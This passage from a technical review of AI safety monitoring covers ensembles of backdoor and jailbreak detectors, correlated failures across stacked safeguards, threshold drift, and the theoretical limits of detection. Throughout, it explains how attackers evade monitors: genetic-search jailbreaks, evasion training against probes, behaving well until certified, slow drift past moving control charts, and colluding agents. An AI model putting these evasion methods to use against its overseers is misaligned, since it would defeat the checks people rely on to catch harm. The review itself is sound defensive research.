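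| Activations, Llama-2 | None | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Activations, Llama-2 | General | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Activations, Llama-2 | Autoencoder | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Activations, Llama-3 | None | 4% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Activations, Llama-3 | General | 11% | 17% | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Activations, Llama-3 | Autoencoder | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

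General evasion on Llama-3's activations gives the strongest evidence for combining detectors. The autoencoder caught everything before the evasion, so a defender might well have chosen it, but afterwards it caught only 17%, while the Mahalanobis distance still caught everything. Hiding an attack from one detector can also make it easier for another to catch. On the same model's attention patterns, the same kind of training raised PCA's detection rate for the backdoor from 19% to 96%.

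The combination compares much less favourably with the best single detector. The headline figure of 96% is the lowest in the last column, and PCA alone reached 94% in that row. The Mahalanobis distance equalled the combination in eight of the twelve rows. The combination's AUROC, which unlike these percentages takes false alarms into account, was lower than the best single detector's in all twelve.

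These two measures together also put a lower limit on the false alarms. The AUROC is the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates. If a detector catches a share t of attacks while flagging a share f of normal cases, it must catch at least t at every false positive rate above f. The AUROC is therefore at least t × (1 − f), and so

f ≥ 1 − AUROC / t

With no evasion, the combination caught every triggered input using Llama-3's activations and had an AUROC of 0.66. If both figures come from the same data, it must have flagged at least 34% of normal inputs. The same calculation gives at least 13% in every other row. With so many false alarms, a rule that flags an input when any detector fires could catch nearly everything even if the detectors added little to one another.

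The evasion attempts also did not fully test the combined detectors, because none targeted all four at once. Chaudhary and Barez acknowledge that more sophisticated evasion might succeed.

An ensemble can also have too many members. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found this in *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* with a detector for backdoored image classifiers, which they designed to run on a chip. They compared ensembles of different sizes with a single Mahalanobis distance over all the measurements together, which had an AUROC of 0.967.

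| Members | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.840 |

The ensemble beat the joint distance only when it had four to seven members, and with twelve it did worse than with one. The members divide up the same activations, so with too many members, each gets too little signal and adds mostly noise.

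The six-member ensemble looks clearly better than the joint distance, but it is the best of nine sizes, so some of the margin may be luck. Chatterjee and colleagues used fixed triggers and left adaptive ones to future work. The lesson for defenders is to compare any ensemble with a joint score before assuming that adding detectors makes a system safer.

### Three views of an attack on a computer

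Research on computer intrusions gives a clearer example of what different kinds of signal can add. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns system logs into a network of programs, files and internet connections, linked by actions such as a program reading a file.

The detector gives each item three scores, which measure how unusual its own description is (such as a file's location), how unusual its place in the network is, and how implausible its interactions are. It converts each score to a percentile among normal items, then applies seven rules, each of which uses one, two or all three scores. It raises an alarm if at least four rules flag the item.

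The test data come from US government exercises in which professional attackers broke into monitored computers. The table adds up the results over six datasets with 491 malicious items.

| Detector | Malicious items found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All three views | 149 | 37 |
| Without descriptions | 138 | 341 |
| Without network position | 102 | 54 |
| Without interactions | 48 | 1,040 |
| Velox, an existing detector of odd interactions | 43 | 819 |
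| Velox combined with MAGIC, a detector of odd items | 49 | 1,541 |

The full detector found more malicious items than any other version in the table and raised fewer false alarms, so unequal false positive rates cannot explain its lead. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues also report results for the best single view, interactions, on its own. Adding the other two views cut false alarms from 36 to two, but also reduced the number of malicious items found from 95 to 91.

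Harmless changes usually look odd in only one view of the system. A software update, for example, creates files with new names, but they occupy familiar places in the network and other programs use them as before. Parts of an attack tend to look at least slightly odd in every view. A rule that requires the views to agree can therefore separate the two, whereas a rule that responds to any single odd signal would flag both.

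The combination of Velox and MAGIC, which added the scores of these two existing detectors, did much worse. It repeated many of MAGIC's false alarms and found only six more malicious items than Velox alone. Having several views is therefore not enough if the defender combines them badly.

The recorded attackers did not know about this detector, but one attack it missed shows how an informed attacker might evade it. The attack involved a malicious Android app, and one item in it was more unusual than 98% of normal items in all three views. None of that item's scores was extreme, however, and its combined score fell just below the threshold. An attacker who knew the detector's rules could deliberately keep scores within these limits.

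### All three places at once

Few studies combine incoming requests, internal activity and agent trajectories in one test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind paired text with activations, but their monitors judged one exchange or one prompt at a time. The email contest also judged each message separately, and the two ensembles for backdoors used only the model's internal activity. None of these studies monitored patterns across requests or accounts, or tracked an agent through the steps of a task.

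The missing comparison matters because attackers in Anthropic's contest and the email contest needed many attempts, and a stateful monitor like Brown and colleagues' could use this repetition as evidence.

Abdelnabi and colleagues have published every attempt with a time and an anonymous team number. Researchers could use these records to check how many teams a monitor of repeated requests would have stopped before their first success, and how many false alarms it would raise on ordinary email. The result would probably overstate how well the monitor works, since the participants faced no penalty for failed attempts and had no reason to disguise the repetition.

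## Do the different signals fail together?

A second monitor stops more attacks only if it catches some that the first one misses. Suppose either of two monitors can raise the alarm, and they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both monitors always miss the same attacks. If each monitor misses 10% of attacks, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%.

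| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, more than six times as many attacks get past both monitors as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The second monitor still catches over a third of the attacks the first misses, so correlated monitors can be worth combining. Correlation also reduces the combined false alarm rate. If two monitors each flag 1% of normal requests, together they flag 2% when their false alarms are unrelated, but only 1.4% when the correlation is 0.6.

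Monitors that work in completely different ways can still have correlated misses, because some attacks are hard for any monitor to catch. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each of two monitors misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the others, or 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 6.8% of all attacks get past both monitors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.64.

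Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some safety-critical systems relied on several separately written programs to check one another. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-warning program without discussing it with each other. In a million tests, six versions never failed and every other version was right more than 99% of the time. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed at once.

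### Seven safeguards around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) looked for the same problem in defences against jailbreaks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more often. The attacker had 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and knew which safeguard it faced.

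They separated three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Are the same requests vulnerable, if the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard?
- Do the safeguards fail on the same input?
- What gets through the assembled stack, if the attacker targets all the safeguards together?

An attacker may be able to beat each of two safeguards separately without having a single prompt that beats both. Suppose someone wants instructions for making a poison. A fluent story might get past a filter for strange text but not past a model that judges meaning, while a garbled prompt might get past the model but not the filter. Using both safeguards would then stop both prompts, but the request could still succeed if some other prompt gets past both.

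The main attack was a genetic search that combined sentences from a pool of 30 into an introduction for the harmful request, kept the most promising combinations and varied them over 30 generations. Attacks on a safeguard started from the best prompts the search had found with no safeguard in place. In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. The researchers ran each attack three times. The attack success rate in the table is the share of these 300 attempts that produced an answer that a separate language model graded as harmful. The last column covers 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

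| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
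| Guard model with 8 billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model, which classifies prompts and answers by a written safety policy, provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. Voting over altered copies helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

The second attack reversed this ranking, although it tried only about 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the genetic search. Its success rate was 22% with no safeguard, 19% against the guard model and 7% against the system prompt, which had been useless against the genetic search. If the attacks on the guard model had a head start here too, that may hide some of the guard model's effect. A defender who had tested only the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the system prompt, the best safeguard against the second. This is a good reason to keep several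 safeguards, even though most looked worthless in the first test.

The middle-layer probe shows how misleading an AUROC can be. It separated the benchmark's harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original form, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search. The highest score among these prompts was −10.5, well below the alarm threshold of −5.2. The early-layer probe seems to detect mostly topics, since it separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

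### How much agreement is due to the attack?

Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded against each safeguard and correlated the results. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. On their own, these correlations suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

But two runs of the attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, across three comparisons that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, so no pair was distinguishable from two attacks on the model without a safeguard. When the researchers accounted for how easily each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation among the pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Most of the agreement arose because some requests were easier than others, much as in the example with hard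 and easy attacks. The attack that rewrote its own prompts gave the same overall result.

This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently. We also can't learn much from it about safeguards that work, because most of those tested had no effect on the attack. Comparing two ineffective safeguards is almost the same as comparing two runs against the model with no safeguard. The guard model did work, but it let so few attacks through that its correlations with the other safeguards, all between 0.01 and 0.11, are hard to interpret. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that the method is informative only when safeguards sometimes fail.

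For the second question, every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, taken from one run of all eight searches. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both always passed on the bare model's answer. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800.

A monitor can also block many prompts while preventing few harmful answers. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but harmful answers were almost as common as without it because most of the blocked prompts would not have produced one anyway. Researchers can detect both problems by also running the prompts on the unprotected model.

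### The assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the genetic search succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3% against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to draw a conclusion from, so the researchers also attacked the other six safeguards without the guard model.

Testing the six safeguards separately and counting only the requests that got past every one would suggest an attack success rate of 47%. The actual rate with all six combined was 57%, compared with 65% for the best safeguard alone, so combining them gave less than half of the expected improvement. Four pairs of safeguards also let through more attacks than the separate tests suggested, and none of these pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

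Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards. Luck in the search probably explains much of the gap for the pairs. With no safeguard, each run succeeds on 74% of requests and two runs have a correlation of 0.62, so the share on which both succeed is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

Combining the results of two tests run with no safeguard would suggest seven percentage points of protection. The gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points. Either way, a defender who combines separate test results will overestimate how well the safeguards work together.

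The evidence for interactions is much clearer on harmless requests, because those tests involved no attack search and so the results didn't depend on a search's luck. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the stack refused 398. *DefenseComposer* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent, which completed a required transaction under each defence separately but produced malformed output when all of them ran together.

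The six-safeguard stack also looks worse once these refusals are counted. Compared with its best single safeguard, the stack reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 57% but increased refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 82%. At the same false positive rate, the single safeguard might have stopped more attacks. Similarly, in earlier work on image classifiers, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) found that an adaptive attacker could defeat three combinations of weak defences with only small changes to the images.

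### Which signals miss different attacks?

When monitors work in different ways, their misses can be nearly unrelated, at least when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested monitors on written examples of agent actions, such as deleting a database. Of these examples, 560 were harmful enough to block. Some monitors were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 text patterns.

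| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern list and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

By the formula, the judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Yang also found that a monitor's own accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it adds to a stack. Adding patterns to the list cut its misses by a fifth, but a stack of the list and three judges caught nothing new, because each action the original list had missed was either already caught by the judges or still missed by every monitor.

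It is not enough for monitors to miss different attacks if one of them is weak. The pattern list missed 53% of the actions in a cloud-computing set that its patterns did not cover. An attacker who knew the patterns could also write an action that matched none of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how quickly the benefit of similar judges runs out. Nine language models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

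k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Unlike in the jailbreak study, the difficulty of the questions explained little of the shortfall, only about 7% in the main analysis. Similar models may therefore share mistakes for reasons beyond hard cases. That would fit the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that a probe complements a text classifier better than a second text classifier does.

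*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that one signal can catch attacks another misses. The paper tests Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, and a simple filter for improbable text. With thresholds set to flag 5% of real users' prompts on Llama-3, MTK caught an average of 74% across twelve kinds of jailbreak and the filter caught 23%. One kind, SAA, adds a template and a string of strange text to the request. MTK caught only 0.2% of these prompts, while the filter caught all of them.

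The strange text hid these attacks from MTK. When the researchers removed it from a larger set of requests in the same style, MTK's detection rate rose from 0.7% to 97%. Removing the text should also make the prompt look normal to the filter. An attacker using this method would therefore have to choose which monitor to evade, because the text that hides the attack from MTK sets off the filter. Removing the text had the same effect on Llama-2, but on Vicuna it raised MTK's detection rate only from 2% to 7%.

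Tehabsim and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker might find fluent text that hides a request from MTK just as well. This is a serious possibility because Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts with a strange suffix but none of the 100 fluent ones.

A defender can also add examples of a missed attack to the detector's reference prompts, but this may make it worse at detecting other attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style ones, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral-7B, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and detection of the rest fell from 47% to 10%.

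### Thresholds fail on different normal traffic

The formula so far covers missed attacks, but a combination also depends on every threshold producing the expected number of false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless benchmark requests and 15% of another harmless set. Both sets are a demanding test because they contain requests that resemble harmful ones.

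The problem also occurs with ordinary users. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a standard collection of instructions. On prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot, MTK flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 the average detection rate fell from 97% to 57%. Part of the original detection rate had depended on a threshold that caused more false alarms than the first test showed.

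A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. For SAA on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. With a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use the model's internal activity caught more than 42% of attacks on any model, averaged across the twelve kinds of attack.

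Raising the threshold until false alarms disappear on one set of tasks can still leave false alarms on new tasks, and it can make the monitor miss real problems. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a monitor that compares texts for similarity. At a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, the monitor flagged 8% and 36% of their replies to new harmless tasks. For the first model, the higher threshold also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one.

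Conformal p-values have the same weakness, because their guarantee holds only if new normal cases come from the same source as the reference cases. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a guaranteed false positive rate of 1% flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages from a different collection.

False positives add up when several monitors are used together. Suppose four independent monitors have a combined false positive rate of 1%, as in the earlier example. If a change in normal traffic makes each monitor flag five times as many harmless requests, their combined rate rises to 4.9%. A new kind of customer could easily affect all four at once.

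Defenders can reduce the problem by calibrating on several kinds of normal data and using the highest of the resulting thresholds. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this for watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in AI-written text. A threshold based on unmarked text from one source flagged up to 4.7% of unmarked text from other sources, when the target was 1%. Calibrating on four sources kept the false-alarm rate for each near the target and made the detector only modestly less sensitive. The method covers only the sources included in the calibration.

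### What follows for whole-system monitoring?

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a reason not to assume that a stack of safeguards is strong because its parts look different. But none of their seven safeguards compared requests across accounts or followed an agent through a task, so the study cannot show whether whole-system monitors of this kind would miss the same attacks as a probe or a guard model.

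The signals may fail together on some attacks and separately on others. A monitor like Brown and colleagues' uses evidence from repeated attempts that a monitor of single prompts doesn't use. But if a prompt gets past the other monitors easily, the attacker needs few attempts, and the monitor of repeated requests may miss the attack too. The number of attempts a company can observe also depends on where the attacker searches. The genetic search tried hundreds of prompts per request, which would be conspicuous on a company's service, but someone attacking an open model can run the search on their own computer and send only the final prompt.

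Defenders should therefore measure how much the monitors' failures overlap, rather than infer it from how the monitors work. Testing each monitor on its own is still useful for finding out which ones detect any attacks at all.

### Testing the complete monitor

The decisive test is to attack the complete monitor, with its parts in the order in which they will run. *DefenseComposer* shows one way to do this. An attacking language model received the ordered list of defences and the results of its earlier attempts, and could try up to five versions of each attack. The test included only tasks that the agent could complete under every stack of defences when there was no attack, so a stack could not look safe just because it stopped the agent from working.

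Testing against one kind of attack is not enough, as the guard model's results show. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two broad comparisons of defences, and neither found a defence that was best against every attack. Averages can hide poor detection of particular attacks, so researchers should also report detection for each kind of attack.

Researchers need to repeat the attacks too. After two runs on Llama-2, the attack's correlation with itself was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards had a higher correlation, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. After a third run, the attack's correlation with itself fell to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded it. The estimates varied so widely that Alotaibi and Ahmed drew no conclusion about the pairs on Llama-2.

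The complete monitor needs a separate test for false alarms, using recent traffic that wasn't used to set the thresholds. This test must be repeated when the underlying model changes, because an update can shift a probe's scores even if the probe still ranks requests correctly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes resetting the threshold after each update with a saved set of harmless prompts.

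## Can an attacker remain statistically invisible?

Even a monitor that does well in all these tests has a limit that no design can remove. An alarm depends only on what the monitor observes, plus any randomness built into the monitor. If the observations have exactly the same distribution with and without the attacker, the alarm goes off equally often in both cases, so

true positive rate = false positive rate

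at every threshold. A monitor that flags 1% of normal cases then catches 1% of attacks, and its AUROC is 0.5. More data or a better statistic makes no difference.

The limit applies to the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of observations occurs. An attacker who matches each measurement separately can still stand out. Suppose customers complain in half of a service agent's sessions, and the agent normally issues refunds in exactly those sessions. An attacker then makes the agent issue refunds at random in half of all sessions. Separate monitors for complaints and refunds still record the usual 50%, but a quarter of the sessions now contain a refund without a complaint, which never happens in normal use.

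This is the theoretical case for monitoring inputs, activations and trajectories together. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents that secretly coordinate, for example to rig an auction. If a monitor combines the wording of the agents' messages with their timing and tool calls, the agents have to suppress evidence in all of them at once. Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works.

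Few attackers achieve an exact match, so it matters how much a small difference gives away. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence ε. For each observation, take the logarithm of how much more probable it is without the attacker than with one, and average this over normal behaviour. The result is zero only for an exact match, and a standard bound that Ghanem uses limits every possible test:

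true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ √(ε/2)

If ε is 0.005, the gap is at most 0.05, so a monitor with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 6% of attacks. But the divergence adds up over independent observations. After 200 of them it reaches 1, and the bound on the gap rises to 0.71. An attacker therefore stays hidden for only a limited time unless the match is exact.

An attacker cannot exactly match the statistics of normal use if the monitor measures the harm directly and the attack makes that harm more common. Matching is easy when the harm happens outside what the monitor measures. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words, and the monitor then cannot distinguish them by the request, the activations or the answer.

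A monitor can also fail when the observations do differ, because finding the difference may take too much computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that any language model has a variant that can answer suitably disguised harmful prompts much as the original would answer the plain versions, while no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones. The model has enough time to undo the disguise, but the filter does not. The theorem shows only that such models can exist, so current models may not be among them. It also covers only filters that read the prompt. A probe on the activations could in principle do better, because it can use the work the model has already done to decode the request.

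### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker can match the statistics of a whole sequence of normal observations. The victim in the experiments is a program that controls a simulated machine, such as a cart with a pole balanced on it, and the attacker controls the sensor readings. Earlier attacks altered each reading to provoke the worst possible action, so the altered readings contradicted one another. They might show the pole leaning left and an instant later leaning right, which no real pole can do.

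An illusory attack feeds the victim false readings that follow from one another by the ordinary laws of motion. The attacker first shows the victim a false starting position, such as the mirror image of the true one. Each time the victim acts, the attacker calculates how the machine would have responded from the false position and shows that result instead of the true one. The victim therefore acts to balance the pole shown in the false readings, and the real pole falls.

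Each starting position must also appear as often under attack as it does normally. Suppose a machine starts on the left a third of the time and on the right two thirds of the time, and the victim has to act differently in each case. An attacker who always shows the wrong side makes "left" appear two thirds of the time, which is detectable after enough runs. To stay invisible, the attacker can show "right" whenever the machine starts on the left, and "left" in only half of the runs where it starts on the right. "Left" then appears in a third of the runs, as it would without an attack, but the victim also sees the true position in a third of the runs. In the paper's version of this example, the victim's expected reward is 1 with no attack, 0 under the detectable attack and 1/6 under the invisible one.

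Franzmeyer and colleagues then ran tests on four standard control tasks. Their detector had learned how each machine normally moves, and it kept a cumulative sum of anomalies, tuned to a false positive rate of 3%.

| Task | Flagged, no attack | Flagged, standard attack | Flagged, illusory attack | Reward, no attack | Reward, standard attack | Reward, illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
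| CartPole | 3.2% | 100% | 3.1% | 500 | 9 | 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 100% | 3.0% | −189 | −1,387 | −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 2.9% | 2,595 | −1,644 | 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 958 | −762 | 679 |

The detector flagged the illusory attack about as often as it flagged normal runs. If the attack perfectly matches the statistics of normal readings, the theory guarantees this result for any detector working from those readings. The victim's rewards measure how much harm an invisible attacker can still do. On CartPole the illusory attack was almost as damaging as the standard one, but on Hopper the victim kept 71% of its normal reward.

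People did no better than the detector. Ten graduate students watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and marked the ones that looked different from an introductory video. They marked 34% of normal clips, 81% of clips with the standard attack and 32% of clips with a learned version of the illusory attack, which matches normal behaviour only approximately. With only ten participants and so many false alarms, the study could have missed a modest difference between the illusory attack and normal clips.

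An illusory attack requires an accurate model of the machine and control over everything the victim observes. One sensor outside the attacker's control could expose the forgery. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who has to learn the model by eavesdropping. The paper's detector compares the rewards and states the defender observes with the values it has learned to expect. It can guarantee detection without false alarms only if the attacker's modelling errors distort those values by more than two to four times the defender's own largest error, depending on how much future rewards count. The defender therefore has to know the system considerably better than the attacker does. Defenders can also add small secret variations to their own commands, which can expose an attacker who replays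 old sensor readings, because those readings won't show the machine responding to the variations.

### An attacker who waits for the certificate

The simplest way for an attacker to match normal behaviour exactly is to do nothing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, by Inderjeet Singh of Fujitsu, applies this to safety testing. An evaluator tests a system until there is enough evidence to certify it, then stops. The attacker stays inactive during the tests and acts afterwards, much as the software in some diesel cars kept emissions low only during inspections.

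Singh proved that, with this strategy, the expected number of extra harmful events after certification is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

where H is the number of tasks that the system performs without inspection, v is the chance of a harmful event per task while the attacker is active, and p is the same chance without an attack. The last symbol, γ, is the largest acceptable chance that a clean system fails to get its certificate. Suppose H is 100, v is 0.9, p is 0.225 and γ is 0.05. The attacker then causes at least 100 × 0.675 × 0.95, or about 64, extra events.

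The formula does not depend on how the test works, so a stricter test does not lower the bound if clean systems still pass it 95% of the time. A stricter test also requires more trials. In one of Singh's examples, where harmful events normally occur in 45% of trials, an evaluator would need about 23,000 trials on average to rule out a rate just one percentage point higher. The only ways to lower the bound are to shorten the uninspected period, to limit what an active attacker can do or to refuse certificates to more clean systems.

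The result assumes that the attacker notices the certificate and still has access afterwards, and that nobody can withdraw the certificate. To check that an attack still works after certification, Singh used an agent that does simulated banking tasks and is exposed to injected instructions. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. Each then continued for four tasks, once with the attack switched on and once without. The attack led to an unauthorised transfer or password change in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none of the 191 usable tasks without it.

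Keeping the certificate secret gives only limited protection. In another experiment, the attacker was a language model that received only an unreliable clue before each task. The clue indicated a review 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% afterwards. On average, the model put the chance that certification had already happened at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight uninspected tasks, compared with 1.41 when the clues were random and about 4 for an attacker who knew exactly when certification happened. The benefit of the clues is somewhat uncertain because many tasks in the first half of the experiment had no usable outcome. If all of these had gone against the finding, the difference between the unreliable and random clues could be due to chance. The difference was larger in the second half, which had no missing outcomes.

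### Monitoring with the power to revoke

Singh's remedy is to keep counting violations after certification and to stop the system permanently once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the defender expects a violation rate of at most p₀ in normal use. After t tasks with K violations, the likelihood ratio

L(r) = (r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K)

is how much more probable this record would be at a violation rate of r than at p₀. If p₀ is 0.05 and r is 0.5, each violation multiplies L by 10 and each clean task multiplies it by 0.53. The defender might stop the system when L reaches 20.

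A monitor built for one value of r can miss attackers who cause violations at a lower rate. An attacker who causes violations in 10% of tasks, twice the expected rate, has at most an 18% chance of ever setting off this monitor, because the clean tasks cancel the effect of the violations. A mixture monitor therefore averages L(r) over many rates between p₀ and 1. The term for r = 0.1 doubles at each violation and loses 5% at each clean task. Against the same attacker, this term grows by about 2% per task on average, so the mixture monitor raises the alarm if the deployment lasts long enough. As with the test martingales described earlier, a threshold of 20 means that at most 5% of clean systems ever set off the alarm.

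Singh proved that the mixture monitor limits every attacker, including one who knows the rule and can see the current score. Over H tasks, the number of violations above the expected rate cannot exceed

√(½H(ln(H/α) + c)) + 1, where c = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. This holds for deployments of at least eight tasks. It grows roughly with the square root of H, whereas the damage from an unmonitored attacker grows in proportion to H. With H at 100, p₀ at 0.225 and α at 0.05, the limit is 21.6. Singh calculated that the best possible attacker would achieve an average of 13.7, compared with about 64 in the earlier example, which used almost the same numbers. Doubling the length of the deployment raises this only to about 20.

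A live test used the banking agent again, with 48 runs of 24 tasks for each monitor. The attacker was a language model that had access to the rule and received the score before every task.

| Monitor | Violations per run | Tasks run | Runs stopped early | Share of tasks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0 of 48 | 99% |
| One rate (r = 0.5) | 4.71 | 16.69 | 38 of 48 | 58% |
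| Mixture | 3.81 | 12.21 | 45 of 48 | 68% |

Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack. The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but it also halved the number of tasks the agent ran, to 12.21. Without a monitor, the attacker caused one violation for every two tasks, so that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. Stopping early therefore accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. Most of the rest were avoided because the attacker held back to keep the score low. A more skilful attacker would have caused more violations, since Singh calculates that a perfect attacker would cause 5.62 per run against the mixture monitor.

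The monitor needs a reliable record of whether each task ended in a violation. A program can check this in a simulated bank, but chatbot answers rarely get a reliable label, which is also a problem for WATCH. If the first violation is irreversible, stopping the system afterward is too late. Short deployments also remain difficult. In the replay of four-task runs described earlier, the mixture monitor prevented only 0.44 of the 2.00 violations per run.

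### A reference that moves

Singh's guarantee depends on a fixed expected rate, but normal behaviour changes. If the defender keeps updating the reference to match, a patient attacker can exploit this, as with incoming requests. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this problem in a group of five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning.

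The researchers reduced the agents' answers at each step to a single number and tracked it on a control chart, a method from factory quality control. The chart raises an alarm when the number is too many standard deviations (more than three, for example) from its average over a reference period. Normal learning caused repeated false alarms when the reference period was fixed early in the run, but most of these disappeared when it was always the last 200 steps.

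Then one agent turned malicious and began to answer with a planted phrase. When the agent took 10 steps to reach its full rate of 75%, the chart with the moving reference raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the number mostly stayed within the limits because the limits moved with it. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

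The slow attack works because the monitor's reference moves with it. Suppose an attacker moves the monitored number by 0.005 standard deviations per step, and the monitor compares each value with the average of the last 200 steps. That average lags about 100 steps behind, so the current value is only 0.5 standard deviations above it, however long the attack lasts. With alarms at three standard deviations, the share of steps that trigger one rises from about 0.3% to 0.5%. After 2,000 steps, the attacker has moved the number by 10 standard deviations. With a fixed reference, the average reading would have reached the alarm limit after 600 steps, but so would legitimate learning at the same speed.

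An attacker can evade a cumulative sum that uses a moving reference by keeping each step's deviation below the small allowance that the sum subtracts, so that no evidence builds up. With a fixed reference, the sum also accumulates changes from normal learning.

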